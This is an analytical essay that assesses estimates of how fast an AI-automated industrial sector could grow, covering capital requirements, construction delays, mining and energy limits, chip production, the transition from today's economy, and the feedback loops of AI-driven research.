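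This assumption also may not fit the first AI able to do all human work, which might only just undercut human wages. By Binder's figures, such a system would use about 65 times as much computing as he assumes, far beyond his tenfold case. Replying to a comment as djbinder, he accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could greatly slow growth, but expects the problem not to last, because the cost of running AI of a given ability keeps falling. If he is right, his growth rates describe an economy some time after full automation first becomes possible, and growth could be considerably slower at first.

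### Construction delays

A half-built factory produces nothing, and in a fast-growing economy the materials locked up in it could have produced a lot elsewhere. If capital takes τ years on average to go from production into use, the one-good formula becomes

g × e^(gτ) = (1 − a − d) / b.

In the earlier example, a six-month delay lowers growth from 0.61 to 0.48 a year, and a two-year delay lowers it to 0.32. The loss of growth increases more slowly than the delay because a slower-growing economy loses less by waiting.

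Binder's summary table uses average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Builders add materials gradually, so the average delay is about half the construction time, and six months corresponds to a building that takes a year. This is reasonable by present standards, since most factories take one to two years and Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Even with average delays of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, growth at emergency use would be 0.46 instead of 0.79, and output would still double in a year and a half.

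Regulation is harder to include. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, gives a doubling time of roughly a year even under heavy regulation. The tables support this to the extent that existing rules already raise the cost of American plants, but they contain no information about rules that prevent a plant from being built.

### Running down mines and oil wells

Rapid growth would force miners into poorer deposits, where they have to dig up and crush more rock for each ton of metal. Binder models this by raising the capital that mining needs per unit of output. Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines might need two to three times as much capital over the first several doublings, and iron mines about 1.5 times as much. Together, these increases would lower the growth rate only slightly, from 0.79 a year to about 0.77.

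Copper is probably the most important metal. The average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of buildings and machines would mean mining roughly as much copper as people have mined in all of history. Binder estimates that the poorest ore in use would then contain about 0.37% copper. In an economy ten times the present size, the figure would be about 0.15%, and mines would need 3.3 times as much capital per ton. Below about 0.1%, the copper sits inside ordinary rock instead of forming separate mineral grains, and extracting it takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

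The sector would not soon become ten times as large as the whole economy is now. If it began at 2% of the present economy, that would take about nine doublings. By then it could have replaced copper in many uses with aluminium, which conducts less well but is abundant and light. Some rarer materials look harder to supply. Dysprosium, which keeps strong magnets working at high temperatures, and iridium could each need seven times as much mining capital per ton in a tenfold economy. Both have substitutes, but those for dysprosium in magnets perform much worse.

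Oil is a more serious problem. People have extracted about 1.57 trillion barrels so far, and about 1.5 trillion remain that producers could recover with known methods. Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital stock would use 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels, so present methods could not get the economy to five times its current size. Natural gas would last to roughly eight or ten times, and coal much longer, but burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. (Factories can also turn coal or gas into liquid fuel, which relaxes the limit on oil at some cost.)

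### Power plants as the slowest part

A growing share of energy would therefore have to come from other sources, all of which require more capital than burning fuel does. Binder recomputes the growth rate at emergency plant use for an economy that runs entirely on electricity from one source, using projected 2030 costs. The two fossil-fuel rows are for comparison.

| Energy supply | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years |
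|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels as at present | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Fossil fuels with oil and gas costs five times higher | 0.58 | 1.2 |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 1.0 |
| Wind | 0.65 | 1.1 |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 1.5 |

Solar and wind look good only because the calculation leaves out periods without sun or wind. Adding four hours of battery storage cuts solar's growth rate by a third. A commenter on Part 1 objected that four hours is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. Including enough storage would lower the last row further, at least at those battery prices.

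This also makes the headline rate of 0.59 look too high for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. Binder says the step for costlier mining and fuel, which lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.70, covers the switch to renewable power. But his separate calculations give 0.50 for nuclear power and 0.45 for solar with batteries. Starting from 0.45 and applying the same construction delays gives growth of about 0.4 a year, so output doubles in about 21 months. His later article also puts the electrified economy's doubling time closer to two years than one.

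*The AI Industrial Explosion*, Part 4, also examines energy through *payback times*. An industry's payback time is how long its capital takes to produce enough output to replace itself, including what it uses indirectly through its suppliers. An economy's growth rate cannot exceed one divided by the longest payback time of any industry it depends on. If a solar panel takes ten days to produce the energy that went into making it, a solar-powered economy needs at least a week to double, even if nothing else limits its growth.

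With present technology, oil and gas extraction has the longest payback time, at about six weeks. Electricity generation takes a month, steel 18 days and computing ten days. In an economy that runs on utility-scale solar panels, however, electricity's payback time rises to almost 19 months, which by itself limits growth to 0.64 a year. The growth rate of the whole economy falls from 1.15 to 0.48. (The starting rate is higher than in Part 1 because Binder has removed offices and other capital that exists only for human workers.)

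This is hard to reconcile with the solar estimate in Part 1, where panels without batteries gave 0.61 a year even at 2023 costs, in an economy that was otherwise slower. The gap suggests that the result depends heavily on how the calculation treats the cost of solar equipment, and I would not rely much on the second decimal place of either figure.

Energy is the slowest part of the system, but making it free would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would then set the limit.

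### Equipment and methods for a fast economy

Today's solar panels are poorly suited to an economy that doubles every year. Much of their material is there to help them last 25 years outdoors, but in such an economy, a panel's output in its tenth year is worth very little compared with an extra panel now. A cheaper panel that lasted a year or two could allow faster growth. The same applies to buildings and machinery, which firms have designed for low interest rates and expensive workers.

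Binder estimates how much difference such changes could make using only production methods that exist or once existed. He is most confident about removing whatever serves human workers, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll systems. Combining this with the fastest demonstrated construction times and no regulatory delays gives a rate of 0.88 a year. Better management, shorter-lived equipment and greater use of cheap robot labour raise the rate to between 1.28 and 1.41.

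Binder also looks at older American input-output tables. The free-labour growth rate has more than halved since 1947 because firms have replaced workers with machinery, and each dollar of output now takes more capital. A steel mill from 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but used less equipment per ton, so it could be the better investment if robots did the work. Binder lets the model choose among methods from five different years for 97 comparable products, and with the other improvements this raises the rate to between 1.69 and 1.84. His overall estimate is between 1 and 2 a year, or doubling in four to eight months.

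These estimates are much less solid than Part 1's. The limits on how far engineers could simplify each type of equipment are guesses by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, not measurements. The historical comparison relies on price indices for many products, because a machine from 1987 is not the same good as one from 2017. Binder also did not recompute the cost of depleting natural resources for the new mix of methods. I think the new methods would probably bring some gain, because methods designed for human workers are unlikely to be the best ones for robots, but nobody knows how large it would be.

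Part 4 drops the restriction to known production methods. Binder sketches a solar power system designed for fast reproduction, with thin panels that last one year. With storage and transmission over 1,000 kilometres, it would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. The system could double in about 16 days at best, counting the factories that make the equipment and the time to build them.

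This limit applies to energy supply and assumes optimistic engineering. The design needs perovskite tandem cells, a type of solar cell that manufacturers do not yet produce at scale. World reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, five or six times present energy use. Binder thinks vehicles, robots and silicon chips could be more constraining, because their supply chains are longer and harder to analyse from first principles.

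### Could advanced chip production double every year?

Chips were the main point of dispute in the comments on Part 1. One commenter suspected that doubling the production of cutting-edge chips every year with present technology would be difficult and might be the main bottleneck, but still thought a fairly fast industrial explosion would probably happen.

In a reply posted as djbinder, Binder distinguished how fast the existing economy could grow from how fast an economy built for growth could. He saw no reason for chips to be the bottleneck in the second case, because they are a small part of the capital that economy needs and it can offset long lead times by starting more production earlier. He added that he had not investigated this in detail and that a chip bottleneck might be hidden inside a broader industry.

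That second possibility deserves more attention, because Part 1's capital figures exist for only about 70 broad industries. The calculation therefore uses the same capital per dollar of output for a chip plant as for electronics manufacturing in general, which is surely too little for the most advanced plants. The error may not matter much for the steady growth rate, since data centres make up only 0.5% of output, but the tables provide almost no evidence about cutting-edge chips.

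The commenter was not persuaded. They answered that whether chips hold the sector back depends on whether enormous spending can make up for long lead times in a very complex industry, and that the trouble might come at the fourth doubling instead of the first. If the fast sector doubles every year while chip output doubles every two years, then after four years the sector is 16 times as large but chip output is only four times as large. To sustain that growth, AI systems would need to do the same work with a quarter of the computing.

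*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* gives reasons to expect slow growth in chip production. One is the need for extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Each weighs 180 tons and costs about $300 million, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The essay also argues that more intelligence would do little to speed up the search for defects. Thousands of process steps interact in ways that engineers do not fully understand, so manufacturers have to run real wafers to find out what goes wrong. This argument is persuasive for the first plants of a new design but weaker for copies of a working plant, which are all that Binder's calculation requires. Another commenter suggested expanding production of less advanced chips, which do not need extreme ultraviolet machines.

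In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt expect a shortage of skilled people to limit chip manufacturing. They think a significant expansion from present levels seems plausible, but that manufacturing capacity alone is unlikely to bring cumulative AI computing above 10³⁶ operations by 2034. This evidence applies mostly to the years before full automation, because AI able to do all human work would supply the missing skills.

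Chips currently seem scarcer than power for at least some buyers. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes the management of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, as saying that cloud companies planned their power supply five or six years ahead and now see TSMC's silicon as the bottleneck. Stratechery attributes the shortage to TSMC's own capital spending. If that is right, the shortage reflects how much TSMC chose to invest and is weak evidence of how fast chip production could expand. It does suggest that a sector with Binder's needs would have to start ordering chip plants years in advance.

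Chipmaking seems more likely to delay the sector's growth than to slow it permanently, but this is mostly a judgement about how well money and robot labour can replace scarce know-how. Binder did an industry-by-industry calculation for the whole economy, but nobody has yet done one for advanced chips.

### Other estimates of how fast robots could multiply

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) arrive at a similar speed in *The Industrial Explosion* by counting robots instead of industries. They use a couple of rough methods to estimate how quickly self-replicating robots could double at first, given current physical technology and abundant AI to do the thinking. They estimate that doubling would take on the order of a year, rather than a month or a decade. They call the paper a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

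Binder also cites a 2025 study by Epoch AI, and the models of Hanson and of Trammell and Korinek, as broadly in line with his own result. In Hanson's main case, output doubled every 18 months. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but these estimates are not very independent. All of them assume full automation, which accounts for most of the fast growth they predict, and Davidson commented on Binder's drafts.

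Growth so far has been much slower, with the number of robots in the world last taking six years to double, or about 12% a year, according to *The Industrial Explosion*. People built those robots to meet limited demand, so the figure does not show how fast robots could build one another. The estimates of yearly doubling come from production accounts and engineering judgement, since no one has yet observed an automated factory building a copy of itself.

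## How would the sector get started inside a slow economy?

A growth rate of 0.6 a year applies to a sector that already exists. No country has an automated core of mines, factories and power plants, so the ordinary economy would have to build the first one with ordinary machinery and mostly human workers.

Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long this would take using a short formula and a more detailed model. The formula describes a separate automated sector, which investors supply from outside until it dominates. The model covers 71 US industries that retool together.

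### A formula for the first doubling

Suppose the existing economy produces Y a year and doesn't grow. Each year investors divert a fraction f of that output to the fast sector as machines, buildings and materials. This is the sector's *seed investment*. The sector also puts everything it produces back into its own expansion, so its capital K grows at the von Neumann rate g even without help. Together these give

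dK/dt = gK + fY.

If the sector starts with no capital, then after t years it has

K = (fY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1).

Total output has doubled once the fast sector produces as much as the existing economy. If it takes k units of capital to produce one unit of output a year, this happens when K reaches kY, and solving for the time gives

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/f).

Binder sets k at about 3, the ratio of capital to yearly output in the current US economy. Private investment in structures, equipment and housing is about 13% of GDP. Most other output is consumer goods and services that would be useless to a robot factory, so he treats 13% as a rough ceiling on f.

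With g at 0.6 and f at that ceiling, the formula gives 4.5 years until total output doubles. If investors divert only 0.1% of GDP, or about $30 billion a year in the United States, it gives 12.5 years. Binder's figures for these two cases are about five and twelve years. The table shows the results for other values.

| Growth rate g | f = 13% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.9 | 15.0 | 22.7 |
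| 0.6 | 4.5 | 8.7 | 12.5 |
| 1.2 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 6.8 |

Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 less than triples the wait. Halving g from 0.6 to 0.3 adds 2.4 years if the investment is large and about ten years if it is small. The first row also applies to a sector that could grow at 0.6 but reinvests only half of what it produces.

### Why the amount invested matters so little

The sector's own reinvestment (gK) soon exceeds outside investment (fY). This takes 0.69/g years, or 14 months at a growth rate of 0.6, regardless of f. By the time total output has doubled, outside investors have supplied about a fifth of the sector's capital if f is 13%, and less than half a percent of it if f is 0.1%. If they diverted 13% of output for one year and then stopped, total output would double after 5.7 years instead of 4.5.

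Even so, the sector could not start without the existing economy. If f is zero, K stays at zero. The first robots have to come from factories that people run, using steel, chips and machine tools that people made. Binder's claim that the sector needs nothing from the non-automated economy can only be true once the sector has grown large enough to make everything it uses.

That qualification makes the formula too optimistic about small seeds, because it has the sector growing at full speed from the start. At 0.1% of US output, the sector would own about $40 billion of capital after a year. That would hardly cover its own mines, steel mills, power plants and machine shops, let alone a plant for advanced chips. Until the sector was large enough to make everything it needed, it would have to sell some of its output to buy the missing goods, and its growth would depend on its suppliers. So 12.5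 years is probably too short for a seed that small.

A seed of 13% would divert all investment away from the existing economy. Binder points out that most investment today replaces worn-out capital, so the existing economy's machines and buildings would decay, even though the formula treats that economy as constant. Investors could sustain a seed of 5% with much less damage, and the first doubling would then take six years.

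The value of k is off in the other direction. A ratio of 3 describes the whole US economy, where much of the capital is housing. A sector that grows at 0.6 a year by reinvesting its output must produce at least 0.6 units a year from each unit of capital, so its k can't be above about 1.7. With k at 1.7 and a 5% seed, total output doubles in 5.1 years. Binder's "about five" is therefore still fairly accurate, though for somewhat different reasons.

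### Retooling 71 industries

The formula doesn't account for which goods the existing economy can supply. Machinery makes up a far smaller share of US output than of the fastest-growing mix in Part 1. The same is true of primary metals, which make up 0.6% of US output but 6.7% of that mix. Even investors with plenty of money would be held back because the country makes too few of the machines that make machines.

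Binder's second model addresses this with a hypothetical planner who runs the whole economy. At every moment, the planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its installed capital allows. Its output must cover the needs of other industries, the replacement of worn-out capital, new capital and household consumption. Household consumption of every product stays at today's level, and net exports stay fixed too. Within these limits, the planner builds the largest possible economy with the fastest-growing mix of industries.

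The exact goal makes little difference if the planner looks far enough ahead. According to the turnpike theorem, the best route to almost any target is then to shift into the fastest-growing mix first, grow there, and turn towards the target only at the end. A driver on a long trip similarly heads for the motorway even when it is slightly out of the way.

Industries expand at such different speeds that the economy has no single doubling date. Machinery and metals double within months because their current output is small compared with what rapid growth requires. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, mostly electricity, are the slowest of the industries that matter for growth. They already make up a large part of the economy, so there is little spare capacity to redirect, and new power plants need a lot of capital. Binder uses utilities as a stand-in for the size of the economy because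 every industry needs energy.

The next table shows how many years utilities would take to reach two, four and eight times their present output if new capital started working as soon as someone paid for it.

| Utilities output | Free labour, present plant use | Robots and computing at a price, present plant use | Robots and computing at a price, emergency use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
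| 4 times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

In the last column, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. By then the economy is close to its maximum growth rate, which is 0.71 a year here. (Part 1 has 0.79 for the same case, and the difference comes from grouping 398 industries into 71.) The first doubling takes longer mostly because the mix of industries has to be corrected. The cost of robots and computing hardly matters. Running plants day and night saves almost two years, because existing machine-tool factories then produce more before anyone has built new ones.

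The number of robots at emergency use rises from almost none to more than 20 million around the fourth year, and to hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder compares this with a 2025 Epoch AI study of supply chains for robot parts, which found that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged. The match is loose because the study's range rests on aggressive assumptions about demand. In any case, robots are a small part of the capital in this model, and energy and raw materials take longer to expand.

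Dismantling the old economy would not speed up the start much. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, mostly housing, offices, shops, hospitals and other things that a fast-growing economy would need less of. When Binder lets the planner tear these down and reuse the parts, the first doubling comes at most a few months sooner, even if builders recover an unrealistically large share of the value. People are using most of the buildings, and a house contains little that a turbine factory needs. The fast sector would depend mainly on what the existing economy can produce each year.

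### Delays and saving

When construction takes time, the planner pays for a power plant before it produces any electricity. Nothing is under construction when the model starts, so no new capacity arrives during the first delay. With an average delay of half a year, utilities take 4.1 years to double at emergency use, compared with 2.4 without delays. With a one-year delay, they take 5.6 years, more than three years longer than without delays, presumably because several delays follow one another. Someone has to build the machine-tool plant before the turbine plant, and the turbine plant before the power station.

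Binder considers 0.3 to 0.5 years a realistic average. He bases this on half a year for structures, which matches the fastest large factories today, and about five weeks for equipment.

Saving is harder to predict. With consumption frozen, the share of output going into investment passes 60% by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. US private investment is now about 18% of GDP, and Binder accepts that no real economy would hold consumption down for so long. If consumption can grow after the first year, the doubling takes longer, in one of his cases 3.2 years instead of 2.4. He also caps the saving rate while still protecting today's consumption. The table gives the years until utilities have doubled and then quadrupled at emergency use.

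| Highest saving rate | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4, then 3.8 | 4.1, then 6.0 | 5.6, then 7.8 |
| 50% | 2.6, then 4.5 | 4.3, then 6.6 | 5.8, then 8.4 |
| 30% | 3.8, then 6.6 | 5.3, then 8.5 | 6.7, then over 10 |

Saving more than about 70% makes no difference. If people give up restaurant meals, the economy saves more, but restaurants can't make machine tools, and it takes time to expand the factories that can.

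Binder concludes that utilities would double in roughly four to five years in the most plausible cases. That range depends on people saving about half of output or more, since doubling takes 5.3 years if saving is capped at 30% of output and there is a half-year delay. At 20%, which is closest to what Americans invest now, the first doubling takes just under six years without any delays. Delays would probably raise that to seven or eight years.

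A standard way to estimate whether people would save half of what they produce is the *Ramsey model*, in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later. When the return on investment is very high and the future looks secure, the usual estimates of people's preferences imply saving between half and nearly all of output. In an example from Part 1, this kind of saving lowers the long-run growth rate from 0.59 to 0.32 a year.

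Binder seems right not to rely on the Ramsey model for the transition, because economists fitted the model's preferences to economies growing by a few percent a year. A military race could push saving far higher. If two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the output of the second after two years. Attractive new consumer goods would lower saving, as would the fear that there may be no future to save for.

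### Competition for machines and builders

During the build-up, the fast sector and the lagging industries would compete for many of the same resources. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, making physical goods more expensive at first. Idle factories would restart because their products would be more profitable. More people might work in manufacturing during the boom, even though the new factories would be designed to run without workers.

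The growing sector's demand would raise costs for the lagging industries even if they adopted no AI. A hospital planning a new wing would face higher bids from builders, and a bakery replacing its ovens would compete with robot makers for steel and electric motors. The planner in the 71-industry model keeps everyone's consumption at today's level, but in a market, households whose incomes had not kept up with prices would have to buy less.

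Finance is unlikely to be the main constraint if robots work as well as these models assume. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that robots would earn enough in six months to double their own number, given that the best humanoid robots cost about $100,000 and a robot can work about five times as many hours as a full-time employee. Such returns would attract outside capital, so the number of robots could grow even faster than their earnings alone would allow. Until the market was saturated, the limit on growth would be how quickly manufacturers could build robots.

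That limit is much tighter than the six-month figure suggests. A robot's earnings at present wages determine how soon its owner could afford another one, but they don't produce the machine tools, motors and power plants needed to make it. Some of the extra spending would only raise the price of existing capacity. In the seed formula, if machinery and construction became twice as expensive, 13% of GDP would buy half as much and total output would take about 1.1 years longer to double. That delay is modest for the fast sector, but the higher prices would be a serious problem for a small manufacturer or a town replacing its water pipes.

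Rising prices would also briefly reverse the effect of cost disease by making machinery more expensive relative to haircuts and nursing. The sector's share of output would rise faster than its physical output alone implied, at least until new capacity caught up with demand.

### How markets would change the timetable

The planner can see years ahead which industries will run short, and expands them before anyone places an order. But the owner of a machine-tool company has to guess whether the boom will last. Some caution is reasonable, because an early end would leave the company with empty factories. Binder acknowledges that investors may take a while to redirect their money. If they all waited two years, growth would follow the same path two years later. It would be worse if one essential industry stayed cautious after the others began expanding, because they would have to wait for it.

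Queues are another difference. Part 3 leaves multi-year order backlogs for turbines and transformers out of its construction delays, on the grounds that they measure the length of the queue and not the time it takes to build the product. This makes sense for an economy growing steadily with the right mix of industries. At the start, though, the queue is a large part of the difficulty. A planner would send each turbine to wherever it did most for growth, whereas a manufacturer usually has contracts with earlier customers, and a new buyer must wait or pay a lot to go first. If queues raised the average delay from half a year to a year, utilities would take 5.8 years to double instead of 4.3, with saving at 50%. (Permits and grid connections could add further delays.)

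Binder expects the economy to have already shifted towards automation and capital goods by the time full automation is possible, which would shorten the transition. He doesn't estimate by how much, but this early shift could plausibly offset a good part of the delay from hesitation and queuing.

### If automation matures slowly

The models also assume that automation works fully from the first day. The first robot construction crews would make mistakes, and Binder expects building delays to be longer while they learn. The seed formula gives a rough estimate of how much this would slow growth. If g rises evenly from zero to 0.6 over five years instead of starting at 0.6, total output doubles about 14 months later, whether investors divert 13% of output or 0.1%. The delay is much shorter than five years because the sector keeps receiving outside capital while its own growth is slow, so it already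 has a good deal of capital by the time automation is mature.

A slow start would therefore matter less than automation that never fully matured. If g levelled off at 0.3, a 13% seed would take 6.9 years to double total output, and every later doubling would also take twice as long.

### If most industries lag

The transition model's remaining assumption, that all 71 industries replace people with robots and AI, matters most for the claim about a fast-automating sector. Utilities are slow only because they need so much capital. No industry in the model is slow to adopt AI, so it can't show how much slow adopters would hold back the start. The seed formula fits the question better because its existing economy carries on unchanged, but it assumes that the fast sector already contains every industry it depends on, all automated.

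The fast sector might still need people for some tasks. Binder argues that if humans had to handle one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because workers freed from the other 19 could do the remaining one. When most industries lag, they free hardly anyone, so almost all the spare workers come from the fast sector itself. Even so, the first doubling of the economy's total output looks feasible. If the sector's production without automation would take about as much labour per unit of output as the rest of the economy, matching the existing economy's output with one task in 20 left to people would require about 5% of the present workforce. The sector could probably hire that many people by offering higher wages, although finding enough with the right skills could take longer.

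Getting started would be much harder if an entire supplying industry stayed manual, and construction is the obvious candidate. It is the largest industry in the fastest-growing mix, with about four times its present share of output, although it isn't one of the industries that define the fast sector. A fast sector as large as the existing economy would need roughly four times the country's current construction output, on top of what is already built each year. If human builders could expand their output by 10% a year, reaching that combined total would take about 17 years.

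The sector could shorten that time by hiring builders away from housing and offices, or by making most of each building in a factory and assembling it on site. Current prices are also a rough guide to how much building such an economy would need. Still, Binder's estimate of four to five years depends on automating construction along with everything else. A sector limited to AI, chips, energy and robots would probably take much longer to double total output.

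## Could research by AI make the sector's growth accelerate?

The growth rates so far come from copying existing equipment. With fixed technology and no shortages, a sector that doubles every 14 months will still double every 14 months a decade later. Its growth rate will rise only if its equipment becomes cheaper, more productive or quicker to build. Halving the machinery needed per unit of output would double the growth rate once, so the equipment has to keep improving for growth to keep accelerating.

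Some of the gains from AI would come only once. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that AI could raise physical output about tenfold just by directing human workers. Individual workers would become about twice as productive, better-run firms would produce about three times as much, and people leaving office jobs could double the manual workforce. Growth from this source would stop once people were working as efficiently as they can.

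### Learning by building robots

Products usually get cheaper to make as manufacturers produce more of them. Davidson and Hadshar have no reliable estimate of this effect for robots, so they use figures from other industries. Costs halve after one to 2.5 doublings of production in hardware, two to ten in energy, and about three in the economy as a whole. Computer chips are a famous outlier, at 0.2 doublings. They conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

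The table shows how many years a stock of robots would take to reach each size in this case, if it starts out growing at 0.6 a year.

| Size of the stock | Growth rate never rises | Rate doubles every 5 doublings | Every 3 doublings | Every doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 64 times | 6.9 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,024 times | 11.6 | 6.3 | 4.5 | 1.7 |

Unless learning is very fast, it has little effect on the first few doublings, but it has a large effect on later ones. In the last three columns, the formula gives infinitely many robots after 8.3, 5 and 1.7 years, so it must fail at some point.

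Construction time is one reason growth would not double each time the machinery needed per unit of output halved. With a six-month delay, the earlier one-good example grows at 0.48 a year. Three successive halvings would raise that to 0.82, then 1.29, then 1.90. Growth would be about four times as fast instead of eight, unless builders also became quicker.

A bigger problem is that robots are a small part of what the sector has to build. In Binder's tables, making robots and computing free raises the growth rate only from 0.56 to 0.61 at present plant use. The rate would double only if power plants, machine tools and buildings became cheaper too. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that some other type of capital with a worse learning curve could hold growth back. Electricity is the obvious candidate, since it is already the slowest part of the system and energy industries have some of the slowest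 learning curves on their list. For the sector as a whole, five doublings therefore looks more realistic than one, and it could take more.

Learning may also work differently when production grows much faster than it ever has. In the historical data, output grew as the years passed, so some of the fall in costs may come from years of research that had little to do with output. The figures for chips and for the whole economy measure cumulative research spending, so applying them to robots assumes that research doubles whenever the number of robots does. A motor factory that doubles its output in one year also has less time to find out which bearings fail than one that takes ten years. But AI systems might learn more than human engineers from the same number of motors, in which case costs would halve after fewer doublings of output. The historical data can't show whether this would happen,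 because people did all the learning.

### When AI improves AI

The feedback loop is much shorter for software, because a company can run millions of copies of a better AI system as soon as it has trained one, whereas building millions of robots would take years. Software also improves faster at present. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, computing per dollar about every two years, and robot technology perhaps every one to four years.

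Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the hypothesis that AI able to do all AI research would quickly build a better AI researcher, which would build a better one still. Whether each round would be faster than the last depends on how quickly discoveries get harder to make. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) express this as the *returns to R&D*, which equal r if doubling research input multiplies software efficiency by 2^r.

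Suppose AI does all the research, each doubling of software efficiency doubles the research it can do, and the first doubling takes a year. In a simple version of the model, the next two doublings take about eight and a half months and six months if r is 2, but two years and four years if r is 0.5. Research is fully automated in both cases, so automation alone doesn't guarantee acceleration.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the favourable case *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that AI progress speeds up even if the number of human researchers, the amount of computing and all other outside inputs stay fixed. The historical evidence on research without a feedback loop from AI is discouraging, because steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more researchers.

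### Several fields that help one another

AI could also help design better chips, which would let researchers run more AI. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek model this kind of connection in their 2026 paper. Discoveries in one field, such as software, can make research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research.

Their condition for acceleration resembles the von Neumann calculation. Let M_ij be the percentage by which the yearly addition to field i rises when the level of field j rises by 1%. Growth accelerates if

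ρ(M) > 1,

where ρ(M) is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix M.

Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises yearly progress by 0.6% in software and 0.5% in chips, and a 1% improvement in chips raises it by 0.6% in chips and 0.5% in software. Progress in either field alone would slow, because 0.6 is below one. When the two fields improve each other, the matrix of these effects has a largest eigenvalue of 0.6 + 0.5, or 1.1, and growth accelerates because this is above one. If a 1% improvement in software raised progress in chips by only 0.2%, perhaps because engineers still had to run every test wafer by hand, the eigenvalue would fall to 0.92 and progress in both fields would slow.

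Automating research strengthens these effects. Better software makes human researchers only somewhat more productive, but when AI does the research, better software is equivalent to more or better researchers in every field where AI can work.

The software loop runs entirely inside AI companies. The chip loop also stays within the fast sector, but it takes longer because it runs through chip plants. The broadest loop, in which AI raises GDP and a richer economy invests more in computing and research, also requires growth in the lagging industries.

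### Is the software loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the software loop as a product of three numbers:

- the return to research;
- the proportional rise in research effort from one more unit of AI capability;
- the units of capability gained from a given proportional rise in software efficiency.

The loop sustains itself if the product of the three numbers exceeds one. Capability here means an AI system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1. The third number is about 6.5. One more point on the index, which is the gap between the successive Anthropic models Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15% for the loop to sustain itself.

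The second number is the hardest to measure. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Even if that is correct, the gain is only about 9% per point. The product is then about 0.56, a little over half of the 1 required for growth to accelerate. Engineers would have had to become almost twelve times as productive to reach that threshold.

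Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation is very rough. Estimates of yearly progress in software efficiency range from about 1.5-fold to tenfold, depending partly on which stages of training they cover and how large the AI systems are. In a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The next table shows the product recalculated for these smaller productivity gains and for faster software progress, with research inputs still tripling each year. Software progress slower than threefold would lower the figures further.

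| Productivity gain over 16 points | Software efficiency triples each year | Software efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination gives a product above one, and its fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Speeding up people's work also raises total research effort by less than the table assumes, because experiments need computing too. If researchers' work accounts for a third of research costs, making researchers four times as productive raises research effort only about 1.6 times. The product in the central case then falls to 0.19.

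The main reason to expect a higher figure is that 9% is an average over the whole period. If all of the fourfold gain came during the last eight of the 16 points, the recent effect would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been increasing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The evidence favours their conclusion that the loop is currently too weak for this, but is too poor to show how far it falls short.

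### Paying for more computing out of revenue

The calculation so far leaves out the revenue from better AI, which can be spent on more computing to improve the AI further. Cunningham and colleagues note that output in their model can mean either GDP or the revenue of a single AI company. A company could therefore pay for this loop out of its own sales long before AI had a large effect on the economy.

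The money loop's contribution depends heavily on whether it is measured with AI companies' revenue or with GDP. If the software loop contributes 0.56, the money loop has to supply the other 0.44 to reach a total of 1. By the paper's formula, more computing for training would supply that much if each point on the index raised revenue by about 7%. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, or between 7% and 11% per point over the same 16-point gain. With GDP in place of revenue, the contribution is close to zero. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. On average, they expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three.

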